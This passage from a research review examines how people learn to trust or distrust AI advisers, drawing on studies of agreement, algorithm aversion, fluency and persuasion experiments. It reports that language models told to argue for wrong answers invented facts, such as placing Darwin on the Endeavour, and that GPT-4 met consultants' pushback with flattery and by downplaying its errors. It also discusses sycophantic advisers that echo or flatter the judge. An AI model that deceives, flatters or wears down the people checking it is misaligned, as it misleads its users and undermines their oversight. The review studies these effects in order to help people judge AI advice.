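The final premise is that judges are right more often when they feel sure. If so, an adviser's agreement on those questions is better evidence of the adviser's accuracy, and judges should give it more weight. For a judge who is right 90% of the time, the same two advisers would agree with the judge on 74% and 58% of questions, which doubles the gap between them.

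Learning this way is slow even when every premise holds. A judge who is 70% accurate would need about 300 questions with each adviser for the gap between the two advisers to reach twice its standard error, a common rough test. A judge who is 90% accurate on the questions would need about 70, and one who learned the correct answers would need about 40.

Pescetelli and Yeung tested the idea on 46 people who judged which of two briefly shown boxes contained more dots. The program adjusted the difficulty so that they were right about 70% of the time. Four virtual advisers, each with a face and a voice, then gave their opinions, and participants could revise their answers. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and the other two 60%. Half the participants heard a tone after each wrong final answer, and the other half got no feedback on individual answers.

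Over 500 trials, participants rated the accurate advisers as more competent and changed their confidence more in response to them. Pescetelli and Yeung found no reliable difference between the groups with and without feedback, but with 23 people in each group, they could easily have missed one. In the group without feedback, the difference in competence ratings between advisers fell just short of significance when tested alone. The effect on how participants used the advice was clearer.

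A second experiment with another 46 people separated accuracy from agreement. Without feedback, participants rated advisers who agreed with them as more competent, and accuracy did not reliably affect the ratings. Accuracy still had a small effect on how much the advice influenced them, so they may have learned more than they could report. With feedback, accuracy affected ratings more than agreement did, but agreement still raised them.

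The evidence that people give extra weight to agreement when they feel confident is weaker. In a third experiment, three advisers were equally accurate and agreed with participants equally often, but one agreed more when the participant was sure, another agreed more when the participant was unsure, and the third's agreement did not depend on the participant's confidence. Without feedback, participants preferred the first adviser to the third, which fits the theory, but their preference for the first over the second was not statistically reliable. With feedback, they rated the second adviser above the first, and the second was in fact more informative.

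People judge AI advice in much the same way. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) had 301 people predict whether participants in speed dating would want to see their date again. After each first answer, a model gave its own prediction. The researchers chose 20 opening cases that most people answer confidently, and designed three versions of the model that agreed with the majority's answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of them. All three versions were right on 70%. In ten further cases, the versions gave identical advice, but people who had seen the most agreement switched to the model's answer more often than those who had seen the least. They did so both when the model was right and when it was wrong, so seeing more agreement had not made them better at telling good advice from bad.

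In a second experiment, with 466 people, Lu and Yin showed participants the model's overall accuracy after the first 20 cases. Participants' reliance on the model then depended on that figure, and earlier agreement no longer had a significant effect. This is encouraging because the correction required only one number and no feedback on individual cases. But judges can use an overall figure only to decide how much to trust the adviser in general, and they still have to work out which answers are wrong.

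### When agreement misleads

The method fails if the adviser makes the same mistakes as the judge. The table below shows two advisers from Pescetelli and Yeung's second experiment, with the numbers scaled to 100 questions, of which the judge gets 70 right.

| | Agreeable adviser | Accurate adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees when the judge is right (70 questions) | 55 | 55 |
| Agrees when the judge is wrong (30 questions) | 25 | 5 |
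| Total agreements | 80 | 60 |
| Adviser's right answers | 60 | 80 |

If the judge counts each agreement as a success and each disagreement as a failure, trust in Guo and Yang's model, with weights of 20 and 50, settles at 0.62 for the agreeable adviser and 0.38 for the accurate one. With outcome feedback, the two figures would swap.

A judge who follows the agreeable adviser also loses the benefit of advice. When the accurate adviser agrees, the judge is right 92% of the time. When it disagrees, the adviser is right in 25 of 40 cases, so the judge does better by switching to its answer. When the agreeable adviser agrees, the judge is right 69% of the time, which is no better than the 70% they manage alone. Its agreement is therefore not evidence that the judge is right, but it may still make the judge more confident.

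Giving more weight to confident answers would help if the judge felt less sure about the 30 questions they got wrong, but not if those errors came from common misconceptions, which people may hold with full confidence. A language model trained on human writing could well share many of these misconceptions.

Flattery produces a more extreme version of the same problem. An adviser that always repeats the judge's first answer will agree every time, but it will be right only as often as the judge and never correct a mistake. People often reveal their own view when they ask a chatbot a question, which lets it do this. An adviser can also flatter without agreeing. Jones and colleagues found that, in conversations between people and language models, flattering the person was the strategy most associated with successful persuasion. *Trust is a two way street* argues that people are also more willing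 to follow advisers who show trust in them, although that trust is usually a poor guide to whether the advice is accurate.

A judge who knows nothing about the subject cannot use agreement to tell good advisers from bad ones. When a is 0.5, every adviser agrees with the judge half the time, regardless of its accuracy. If the judge is wrong more often than right, as people can be on trick questions, better advisers agree less often. The judges in Michael and colleagues' study had not read the stories, so their a was close to 0.5 and they could learn almost nothing about the adviser from whether it agreed with their first answers.

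Judges might wait until they have heard the advice, form an opinion, and count the adviser as right if it matches. But the advice has already influenced that opinion, so they are partly checking the adviser against itself. In *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), the average gap between people's confidence and an AI adviser's fell from 7.9 points before they saw its advice to 3.0 points in their final decisions. Judges can avoid this problem by recording an answer before they see the advice, but that only helps if they already know something about the question.

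People may also scrutinise an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion, according to earlier evidence cited in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisers on personal and moral questions. If so, an adviser whose conclusions a judge shares can make many reasoning errors before the judge notices one, and it will lose less of the judge's trust than it should.

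Pescetelli and Yeung simulated many people learning about each other in this way. When the simulated people made independent errors, they came to trust the more accurate among them, although poor performers were worse at telling who was accurate. When some of them shared a bias and nobody received feedback, those with the same bias came to trust one another and discount everyone else. The same could happen in a team of judges who discuss an AI adviser, and their consensus would then be weaker evidence than it seemed.

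### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Outcome feedback removes the need to rely on agreement, but people can still draw the wrong conclusion from it. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people could see a statistical model perform before choosing whether to bet on it. In the first, 361 people acted as admissions officers, predicting how well business students would do. Some saw 15 of the model's forecasts beside the true results, some made 15 forecasts themselves and saw the results, some did both and some did neither. They all then forecast the performance of ten more students, after choosing whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own.

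Across the five studies, people who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it than people who had not, even though the model did better than the person for 83% of the 741 people who saw both sets of forecasts. In two of the studies, which involved ranking American states by number of airline passengers, human forecasts had nearly twice the model's error.

Participants lost confidence in the model after seeing its mistakes, but in most of the studies they did not reliably lose confidence in human forecasts after seeing larger human mistakes. Part of the reason may be that they expected far too much of the model. In one study, people who had seen no forecasts expected it to rank 30 of the 50 states perfectly, but it got only 6 exactly right. Even among people who thought the model would make more perfect forecasts than they would, those who had seen it perform were less likely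 to bet on it (55%, compared with 63% of those who had not), so low expectations of its precision don't explain everything.

Logg and colleagues found what looks like the opposite, with people relying more on advice they thought came from an algorithm. In one experiment, 202 people estimated a man's weight from a photograph and then received the same advice, 163 pounds, with different labels. They gave the advice a weight of 0.45 if they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 if they thought it came from other people. The pattern held for forecasts of songs' chart positions (0.37 against 0.21) and of whether one person would find another attractive (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the result for attraction, and on average the researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

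The two sets of results are compatible because they concern trust before and after people see an algorithm make mistakes. Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen any. In Dietvorst and colleagues' studies, people who had not seen the model perform also tended to prefer it, or at least did not clearly prefer the human. So people may start out trusting an algorithm more than a person, then quickly lose that trust when they see errors. Jones and colleagues found a similar pattern with language models, where reliance started high and fell only with evidence of inaccuracy.

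Whether people choose an algorithm also depends on the alternative. Logg and colleagues gave people who had seen no forecasts a choice like the one in the airline studies. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, but when it was their own, only 66% did. Some apparent aversion to algorithms is therefore attachment to one's own opinion. An all-or-nothing choice may also make the aversion look stronger than it is. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly.

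Logg and colleagues compared 301 members of the public with 70 people who worked in American national security and made forecasts more often in their jobs. The professionals gave less weight to advice from any source, and when the advice was labelled as coming from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's. The two groups differed in much more than experience, so this doesn't prove that forecasting for a living makes people less willing to take advice. But it suggests that an organisation should not assume its most experienced judges will make the best use of an AI's advice.

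### Practice with feedback

Participants in the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues saw 10 or 15 results and then made a single choice for all later forecasts, so they could not use the model for some cases and not others. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can learn to choose case by case when each answer comes with a sign of how reliable it is.

The 200 participants watched coloured dots move for a second, then saw an AI's verdict on which colour had the most dots, with a confidence score. They had to say whether the AI was right, and learned the answer immediately. The colours had equal numbers of dots, which participants didn't know, so they could succeed only by learning what the confidence scores meant. The AI was right on half of the 50 trials. Its scores were reasonable for one group, too high for another, too low for a third, and reversed for a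 fourth, so that the AI was more often right when it reported low confidence.

With the reasonable scores, participants accepted 48% of wrong answers and 72% of right ones in the first ten trials, compared with 18% and 90% in the last ten. In signal detection terms, their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d', calculated from these pooled rates) rose from about 0.63 to 2.20, while their overall tendency to accept answers (c) hardly changed, going from −0.27 to −0.18. By the end, they had seen the AI fail about 25 times. Participants whose AI was overconfident did just as well by the end, although they accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first.

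Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model in which each person has a baseline trust, b, and a sensitivity to the AI's confidence, w. If the AI reports confidence C, the person's estimate v of the chance that it is right follows from

log[v / (1 − v)] = b + w × log[C / (1 − C)]

After each trial, the person compares v with the outcome, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and adjusts v and w in proportion to the difference. The adjustment to w also depends on how far the AI's confidence was from 50%.

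On average, participants started with b at 0.60 and w at 0.69. Someone with those values gives an answer reported at 90% confidence an 89% chance of being right. If that answer turns out to be wrong and the person adjusts both numbers at an illustrative learning rate of 0.18, they will give the next answer at 90% confidence only a 76% chance. Their estimate for an answer at 10% confidence rises from 29% to 43%, because they now give less weight to the reported scores. In Guo and Yang's model, which has a single level of trust, an error can only make a person more or less trusting overall. Here the same error can make people trust some answers less and others more, which a judge needs to do to become more discerning.

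People can find it hard to give up the natural assumption that high confidence means a right answer. In the group given backwards scores, accuracy rose from 42% to 69%, but 44% of members still had not learned the pattern by the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. Most of those who failed did drop the assumption, but they never went on to treat high confidence as a warning.

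These conditions favoured learning. Feedback was immediate, participants had no opinion of their own to defend, and the scores separated right answers from wrong ones so well that a perfect learner could have reached 97% accuracy. Written arguments don't come with such scores, so a judge has to discover which features go with being right. Fluency, the most noticeable feature, may be unrelated to being right or even more common in wrong arguments. If it is more common in wrong arguments, Li and Steyvers' results suggest that many judges could learn to ignore it but fewer would learn to treat it as a reason for suspicion.

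## Whether people become harder to persuade with fluent AI argument

Participants in Li and Steyvers' study learned what an AI's confidence scores meant. People can also learn to interpret fluency differently, but this does not necessarily make them better judges.

### Why fluency passes for truth

People judge a claim by its content and by how easily they take it in. According to *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, people are more sensitive to the feeling of ease than to its cause. Coherent arguments are easier to follow, so ease can be a fair reason for belief. But a claim can also feel easy because of something irrelevant, such as the colour of the letters.

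In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, 229 students judged 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" and called them true more often when the text colour stood out clearly from the white background. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, estimated this effect at only 0.13 standard deviations, and *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect* notes that experiments with visual contrast have had mixed results. Repetition is much more reliable at making a claim feel easy to process and therefore true.

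Trusting this feeling usually makes sense. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing* points out that people try to surround themselves with trustworthy friends and reliable newspapers, so a claim they have met before is more likely to be true than a new one. Silva and colleagues add that a fact has one true version and many false ones, so any particular false version should turn up less often. Neither reason helps much with a language model that can argue either side of a question equally fluently.

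People also find statements easier to read when they already believe them. A judge may therefore think an argument reads well partly because they agree with its conclusion.

### Repeated claims

In a typical experiment on repetition, people read statements that few could check from memory, for instance that a house fly becomes a great-grandmother in 60 days. Later they rate the truth of these statements mixed with new ones, and they rate the repeated ones higher. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 such studies with 31,184 participants. Repetition raised truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations, after a correction for small studies that may have gone unpublished because they found no effect. The increase was about as large for false statements as for true ones.

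Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia statements up to 9 times in one experiment and up to 27 times in another. In both, the more often people had seen a statement, the truer they judged it to be. Stump, Voss and Rummel (2024), in *The illusory certainty*, report that repetition also makes people more confident in their judgments, whether or not the statement is true.

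Fluency is the usual explanation. According to a rival account, the referential theory, repetition strengthens the links between a statement's concepts in memory, so the statement seems to fit better with what the person knows. Under either theory, rewording a claim should not prevent the effect. Ye and colleagues found no sign that it does, although only 16 of their 366 results involved rewording. An adviser may benefit from the effect when it makes the same point in its opening, reply and closing statement, or when it repeats claims over months of work.

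Judges have some protection against the effect of repetition because their job is to decide what is true. When people rated a statement's truth the first time they saw it, the later effect of repetition was only 0.10 standard deviations, compared with 0.42 when they had first done an unrelated task and 0.47 when they had simply read or listened. This protection seems to fade after about two days, so it may be mostly gone when a judge sees the same claim again the next week.

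In Ye and colleagues' analysis, telling people which statements were false made a difference, but warning them only that some would be false had no detectable effect. Statements that came with some sign that they were false ended up seeming less true than new statements, and corrections given after a delay had the largest effect (−1.12 standard deviations, from seven results). A standing notice that an AI can make mistakes resembles the general warnings, so it probably does little, and telling judges which of the AI's claims were wrong should do more.

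### Learning to treat fluency as a sign of falsehood

If people learn from experience that fluent claims tend to be true, different experience should change that belief. *Reversing the Truth Effect* (Unkelbach, 2007) tested this in three experiments. The first showed that people take fluency as a sign of truth, and the second used feedback to reverse the effect.

In the procedure Silva and colleagues describe, participants first judged easy statements, such as "Aristotle was a Japanese philosopher", and learned after each answer whether they were right. The true statements always appeared in pale colours and the false ones in strong colours. Participants then judged hard statements without feedback and were more likely to call the pale ones true. In Unkelbach's third experiment, what people had learned from colour carried over to repetition, so they trusted new statements more than repeated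 ones.

Feedback on easy cases changed how people handled hard ones, which is encouraging for anyone who has to train judges. Unkelbach and Stahl, in *A multinomial modeling approach to dissociate different components of the truth effect*, also found that repetition automatically makes a statement easier to process, but that people can change how they interpret that ease. Judges can therefore still find an argument smooth, as long as they stop counting the smoothness in its favour.

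Silva and colleagues could reproduce only part of this. In their first experiment, 45 students did the training, some with colours and others with repetition. In the repetition version, every false statement was one the students had read earlier. Both groups judged the easy statements almost perfectly. On the hard statements, the colour group was more willing to call pale statements true than strongly coloured ones, as the training intended. The repetition group still leaned towards calling repeated statements true, with a c of −0.32 for these and −0.10 for new ones.

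Their second experiment, with 47 students, varied colour and repetition together after training with colour alone. The training again reversed the effect of colour, but repeated statements still seemed truer than new ones. This difference was larger than among students whose training had linked strong colours with truth.

Silva and colleagues suggest that a short training session cannot undo an association that people have reinforced all their lives. Good prose is probably more like repetition than colour in this respect, because readers have spent years learning that careful writers tend to know their subject. If so, judges would need far more than the 60 practice statements in these experiments to stop being impressed by good prose.

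Even successful training did not help the students tell true statements from false ones. Their d' on the hard statements inevitably stayed close to zero, because neither colour nor repetition was related to truth in that part of the experiment. The training only shifted their threshold for calling one kind of statement true relative to another. Learning to distrust smooth arguments will likewise improve a judge's verdicts only if smooth arguments in future cases are wrong more often than rough ones.

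### Ten questions with a persuader

A quiz experiment in February 2025 recorded people's answers as they heard one fluent AI argument after another. The experimenters recruited 1,242 people in the United States and assigned some of them to answer ten questions, each with two possible answers. Some of these quiz takers worked alone, while others first discussed each question in a short text chat with a persuader, either another participant or the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

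The questions included trivia, forecasts (such as whether a share price would be higher in two weeks) and items that paired a real answer with an invented one. For each question, the computer randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. The quiz takers knew only that their partner might be a person or an AI and that its input "may or may not be helpful". In effect, each quiz taker went through ten rounds of consultancy with the same adviser. The most accurate quiz takers and the most successful human persuaders earned a £10 bonus, twice the basic fee.

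Claude sometimes made up facts when arguing for wrong answers. When it was asked to make a quiz taker doubt that Darwin sailed on the Beagle, it wrote that Darwin's ship was the Endeavour and that the Beagle had been Captain Cook's.

| | Claude | Human persuader |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance, all questions | 67.5% | 59.9% |
| Compliance when arguing for the right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Compliance when arguing for the wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |
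| Accuracy after right arguments | 82.4% | 78.0% |
| Accuracy after wrong arguments | 55.1% | 62.4% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Compared with that, both kinds of persuader raised accuracy when they argued for correct answers and lowered it when they argued for wrong ones. Claude had the larger effect in both cases. Its advantage in arguing for wrong answers remained when the experimenters excluded the forecasting questions, and also when they excluded the questions that nearly everyone answered correctly alone.

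A follow-up study replaced Claude with DeepSeek v3 and the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. It had no human persuaders, so the experimenters compared DeepSeek with those from the first study on the questions that both studies used. DeepSeek was about as persuasive as the humans when arguing for right answers and more persuasive when arguing for wrong ones (34.7% compliance against 28.2%).

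Compliance with the language models fell as the quiz went on. On the first question, compliance with Claude was about 13 percentage points higher than with the human persuaders, and it fell by about 1.0 point with each further question. Compliance with DeepSeek started about 7 points higher than with the human persuaders and fell by about 0.8 points per question. Compliance with the human persuaders did not change significantly.

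Most of the fall in compliance came when the models argued for wrong answers. Compliance dropped by 1.58 points per question when Claude argued for a wrong answer, compared with a statistically insignificant 0.45 points when it argued for a right one. DeepSeek's figures were similar, at 1.29 and 0.43.

The quiz takers became harder to persuade even though they got no feedback on their answers during the quiz. They learned the correct answers only in a debriefing after the last question, and the debriefing left out the forecasts, which nobody could check for two weeks. Until then, they could judge their partner only by what they already knew and by how it argued.

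### More words, more confidence

Long chats with Claude made people more confident but no more accurate overall. Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the human persuaders about 14. Quiz takers paired with Claude reported an average confidence of 78.9%, compared with 75.3% for those with a human partner and 66.5% for those working alone. But people with Claude got only about 69% of questions right, averaged across right and wrong arguments, which was slightly fewer than people who had no help. They went from slightly underconfident to about ten percentage points overconfident.

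The length of the messages may not be the cause. When the experimenters compared several features of the chats at once, word count no longer clearly predicted compliance, but words such as "absolutely" and "completely" still did. Claude used more of these words than people did, and fewer words such as "maybe". Sounding certain may therefore matter more than writing at length, although nobody varied either one independently.

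Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, directly varied whether judges saw an explanation, but the judges were language models standing in for people. A program predicted a household's weekly electricity use, and a language model explained each prediction in at most 200 words. In one of the five tasks, the judges had to say how far off the prediction was. They were right 39% of the time with the explanation and 42% with only the figures behind it, a difference small enough to be chance. The explanations did not improve accuracy on any task, but they raised the judges' stated confidence, and a control experiment indicated that the rise came from the presence of text rather than its content. Explanations also appeared to make the judges worse at noticing when the program was given data unlike anything in its training.

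These results may not carry over to human readers. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared people's decisions under four explanation conditions and found no evidence that the condition substantially changed how well their confidence tracked their accuracy. This finding is compatible with explanations making everyone more confident by the same amount, but it does not support the idea that a persuasive style worsens calibration.

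### Better judgement or a stricter threshold

Averaged over the whole quiz, Claude's arguments did not make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People who took the quiz alone chose the right answer 70% of the time and the wrong one 30%, a d' of 1.06. People who talked to Claude chose the answer it argued for 82% of the time when it was right and 45% of the time when it was wrong, which is also a d' of 1.06. Claude did make them more willing to accept whatever it argued for, as their c of −0.40 shows. With human persuaders, d' was 1.09 and c was −0.23.

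The fall in compliance during the quiz can be split in the same way. The table is calculated as if compliance changed at a constant rate and passed through its average halfway through the quiz. It also treats the group as a single judge, so it is an illustration, not a measurement of any individual.

| Claude's arguments | Question 1 | Question 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 91% | 87% |
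| Wrong answers accepted | 53% | 39% |
| d' | 1.25 | 1.40 |
| c | −0.69 | −0.41 |

(The d' values are higher here because the compliance rates count a forecast as right if it follows the recent trend, which is all that the experimenters could give Claude when the quiz took place.)

People became a little better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and clearly stricter about accepting any answer. On the fitted line, acceptance of right answers fell from 91% to 87%. It would have fallen to 83% if people had only become stricter, by enough to bring acceptance of wrong answers down to 39%, and would have stayed at 91% if they had only become better at spotting wrong arguments.

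The slope for right answers is so uncertain that acceptance of them could have fallen by anywhere from zero to nine points over the quiz. When acceptance is already near 90%, even a considerable rise in people's threshold for accepting an argument lowers it by only a few points, which are hard to detect. The insignificant slope therefore does not show that people learned to reject only the wrong arguments.

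The stricter threshold improved accuracy in this quiz. With a persuader that is right half the time, the rates in the table give an accuracy of 69% on the first question and 74% on the last. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the same change would lower accuracy from 88% to 85%. The two thresholds give equal accuracy when the AI is right about 78% of the time, and many assistants are more reliable than that on routine questions.

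### Why compliance fell

Marian Friestad and Peter Wright's persuasion knowledge model (1994), from consumer research, gives one reason to expect growing resistance. In this model, people gradually learn how others try to influence them, and recognising something as a tactic changes its meaning for them. A customer who takes a shop assistant's compliment for a sales technique stops enjoying it and starts wondering what the assistant wants. People are more likely to recognise a tactic the more often they meet it.

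Honest persuaders use many of the same tactics as dishonest ones. A quiz taker who notices that Claude always sounds certain can infer that it is trying to persuade them, but not whether its answer is wrong. Persuasion knowledge should therefore mainly make people less willing to accept Claude's answers, right or wrong, unless they find a tactic that is more common with wrong answers.

The language models had a recognisable style. The experimenters used a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to count the repetitive turns of phrase and argument in each quiz taker's chats. The average was 5.3 for Claude, 5.7 for DeepSeek and 3.1 for the human persuaders. About nine in ten people with an AI partner correctly identified it as an AI at the end. *The Trajectory of Truth*, a longitudinal study of repetition, notes that people may attribute fluency to its real source when that source is obvious. A quiz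 taker who recognises the polish as typical of a machine may similarly stop taking it as a sign of knowledge. This could account for the stricter threshold but does not explain any improvement in discrimination.

Novelty is a weaker explanation. If people were impressed by talking to an AI at first and then got used to it, those who wrongly believed their partner was an AI should have shown the same decline. About half of the people paired with a human (161) believed this. Their compliance with wrong answers did not fall significantly, and overall they complied about as much as those who knew their partner was human, though the groups were small enough to hide a modest effect. General tiredness is also an unlikely explanation, since it would have affected the quiz takers with human partners too.

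The best-supported explanation is that people noticed the AI's errors. After Claude had argued for a wrong answer and the quiz taker had remained at least 80% confident in the right one, compliance with Claude was 60.5%, compared with 72.6% otherwise. For DeepSeek, the rates were 57.4% and 67.0%. This agrees with Jones and colleagues' finding that reliance on a language model falls only with evidence of inaccuracy, although here people had to supply the evidence themselves.

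Catching an error probably itself changed how people treated the AI. If people who catch errors simply knew more and would have resisted anyway, a similar gap should appear among those with human persuaders, but their compliance was 59.1% after a caught error and 60.0% otherwise. The experimenters did not plan this comparison in advance, so it needs repeating.

Claude's tone of certainty may explain why people would forgive a human persuader and not Claude. Listeners tend to find a confident speaker credible, but the confidence can count against the speaker once a claim turns out false. A human partner who wrote "I think it's this one" had less credibility to lose.

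If people comply less because they caught errors, they are largely discounting the source, since compliance fell on later questions about unrelated subjects. That was a sensible response to a persuader that lied half the time, but it depended on knowledge that judges may lack. Quiz takers could answer 70% of the questions alone, so they had many chances to notice a false claim. The judges in Michael and colleagues' study had not read the stories and would have had far fewer chances.

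### Conversations over several weeks

Participants spent about half an hour on the quiz. If compliance with Claude's wrong answers kept falling by 1.58 points per question, it would reach zero after about 34 questions, so the decline must level off at some point, but the quiz doesn't show where. Models newer than these two might also keep their advantage for longer or be caught less often.

In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) followed people for longer, but on matters of opinion. Over four weeks, 770 Italian adults had one conversation a week with one of four language models. Each person discussed the same topic throughout (climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation) and rated after every conversation how strongly they held their original view. These ratings stayed largely stable.

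So four rounds of fluent argument did not change most people's opinions. The ratings do not show growing resistance either, since someone can hold a view as firmly as before and still be easy to persuade about something else. People who trusted language models more were more likely to change their opinions, as were people who were more agreeable, were more extraverted, or enjoyed effortful thinking. Those who enjoyed effortful thinking might have been taking good arguments seriously, but an organisation should not assume that such people will be the hardest to mislead.

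### When the judge pushes back

A judge who suspects an error often asks the AI about it. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes how 72 Boston Consulting Group employees did this while using GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. Kate Kellogg of the MIT Sloan School of Management and her colleagues logged all 4,339 of their prompts and classified the tactics in GPT-4's replies.

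GPT-4 defended its answer more insistently as the consultants pushed harder. It first added statistics and other supporting information. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be thorough, but kept its conclusion. When questioned further, it used a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, its logic and its rapport with the user. In some replies it admitted errors but presented them as minor, and in one it apologised for the confusion before pointing out that the user had not supplied any financial data.

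This makes it harder to learn from caught errors. A quiz taker who knew the right answer could ignore Claude, but a consultant who only suspects a mistake has to rely partly on the reply. Steven Randazzo, one of Kellogg's co-authors, told Walsh that people may be persuaded or worn down until they accept the output. An apology can make matters worse if the judge takes it as a sign that the AI has reconsidered.

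An adviser with the right answer should defend it, so insistence doesn't prove that the adviser is wrong. The judge has to ask whether the reply gives a new reason that they can check. Kellogg and her colleagues recommend checking facts outside the chat and asking the model for neutral, academic answers instead of confident stories. Checking facts is the stronger suggestion, because a neutral tone doesn't correct a wrong answer and may make it harder to recognise as persuasion.

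### Short lessons in AI literacy

Organisations could also try to teach judges to resist AI persuasion before they start work. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) built a game called LLMimic in which players act as a language model in training. Players predict the next word, imitate sample answers and choose between replies to earn a reward. They also see how such training can produce biased or manipulative text. A control group watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI.

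Each of the 274 participants then talked to one of three persuasive AI agents. One asked for a donation to the charity Save the Children, one tried to get money for no stated purpose, and one helped to book a hotel while favouring certain "featured" hotels. Those who had played the game had 42% lower odds of complying, which would lower a 50% chance of complying to about 37%. The result was only just statistically significant, and the true reduction in the odds could be anywhere from almost nothing to about two thirds.

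Lower trust does not seem to explain the difference, because trust in AI fell by similar amounts after the game and the video. In the hotel task, people who had played the game spent about a third longer with the agent than the control group did and rated it as more truthful, which would be unexpected if they had become generally suspicious.

Yet persuasion fell in all three situations, including the appeal for charity, so the players may have become harder to persuade of anything. Only the amounts they gave hint that they became more selective. Among people who gave money, players gave more than the control group to the charity ($72 against $62) and less to the agent with no stated purpose ($43 against $61), but these averages leave out everyone who refused.

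A donation is not a right or wrong answer, so Fan and colleagues' data cannot show whether the AI-literacy lesson changed how well people tell right arguments from wrong ones or how readily they accept any argument. Simchon and colleagues could separate these effects for training against misinformation because the experiments they reanalysed tested people on both reliable and unreliable news. A trial of AI-literacy training for judges would likewise need both right and wrong arguments. It would also have to test people again weeks later to see whether any effect lasts, because Fan and colleagues' participants met the persuasive agent in the same session as the lesson.

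## Whether judges can learn without being told the right answer

Liu, Salvi and colleagues found in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) that quiz takers complied with Claude less over the course of ten questions, even though nobody told them the right answers until the end. This suggests that judges can learn about an adviser from what they notice themselves. Jones and colleagues tested the idea more directly by giving people AI advisers with different track records and telling only some of those people the right answers. But those who were never told relied on an adviser that had always been wrong as much as on one that had always been right.

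### Five conversations with one adviser

Jones and colleagues ran four experiments and published their hypotheses and analysis plans before analysing any data. In each experiment, judges answered 30 questions alone (24 in the last experiment), then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each. They could change their answer after each conversation. The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record, and the fifth tested its effect.

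The questions had two possible answers and covered physics, probability, logic and general facts. One asks whether the water level in a swimming pool goes up or down when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the pool. The correct answer is down. In a trial run, 90 students got 47% of the questions right on average, and only 19% of the students got this one right. On questions like this, an adviser has plenty of room to persuade judges either way, but judges have little knowledge with which to catch the adviser's errors.

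Judges rated their confidence in each answer from 0, a pure guess, to 100. For the first four conversations, the researchers picked the two right and two wrong answers that the judge was most sure of. They told the adviser, a language model, which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. An adviser with a perfect record argued for the right answer all four times, one with a mixed record did so twice, and one with a bad record never did. The adviser agreed with the judge's first answer twice and disagreed twice, whatever its record.

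In the fifth conversation, the adviser always argued against the judge's answer. A compliance rate of 50% would be the wrong comparison here, because the judge had already chosen the other answer. Jones and colleagues therefore assumed that a judge whose confidence is c, on a scale from 0 to 1, would switch by chance with probability

(1 − c) / 2

The rate at which judges switch by chance ranges from zero for a judge who is certain to half for one who is purely guessing. In Experiments 1 and 2, judges felt very unsure about the final question. Average confidence was 21% in Experiment 1, which gives a chance rate of about 40%. The adviser's final answer was right for about half of the judges.

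The 123 students in Experiment 1 learned the right answer after each conversation, and the 128 in Experiment 2 did not. Experiment 3 randomly assigned 420 students to feedback or no feedback. Its final question was the one the student had answered most confidently and correctly, so the adviser always argued for a wrong answer and the chance rate was only about 3%. Half of these students saw a hint, a single message stating which answer was correct, instead of having conversations. Experiment 4 recruited 263 adults online, who got feedback and talked to either an AI or another participant. The final question was again one they felt sure about, but half of them had answered it wrong.

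The table gives the compliance rate in the final conversation.

| Experiment | Always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: unsure judges, feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: unsure judges, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: sure and correct, feedback | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: sure and correct, no feedback | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: hints, feedback | 25% | – | 6% |
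| 3: hints, no feedback | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4: AI adviser, feedback | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: human adviser, feedback | 51% | 45% | – |

### What outcome feedback changed

When given feedback, judges in Experiment 1 complied much more with an adviser that had always been right than with one that had always been wrong. Compliance with an adviser that had a mixed record fell in between and did not differ reliably from either. Judges who had seen the adviser make four errors in a row still complied 61% of the time, clearly above chance. They rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, so their distrust was stronger in their ratings than in their verdicts.

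Without feedback, the adviser's record made no detectable difference. Experiment 2 was small and could have missed a gap of about ten points, but not one like the 34-point gap in Experiment 1. Students took part in the two experiments at different times, which might have explained the contrast, but Experiment 3 used random assignment and found the same thing. Its judges complied more with the always-wrong adviser when they got no feedback (48% against 38%), but this difference could easily be due to chance.

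Learning an adviser's record did not always help. In Experiment 3, an adviser with a perfect record then argued for something false. The judges who received feedback had learned the record correctly, and 67% of them gave up a right answer they had been almost certain of, compared with 38% of judges who had the same adviser but no feedback. Outcome feedback protects judges from an adviser that keeps making errors, but it can make them more vulnerable to one that has been reliable and then changes.

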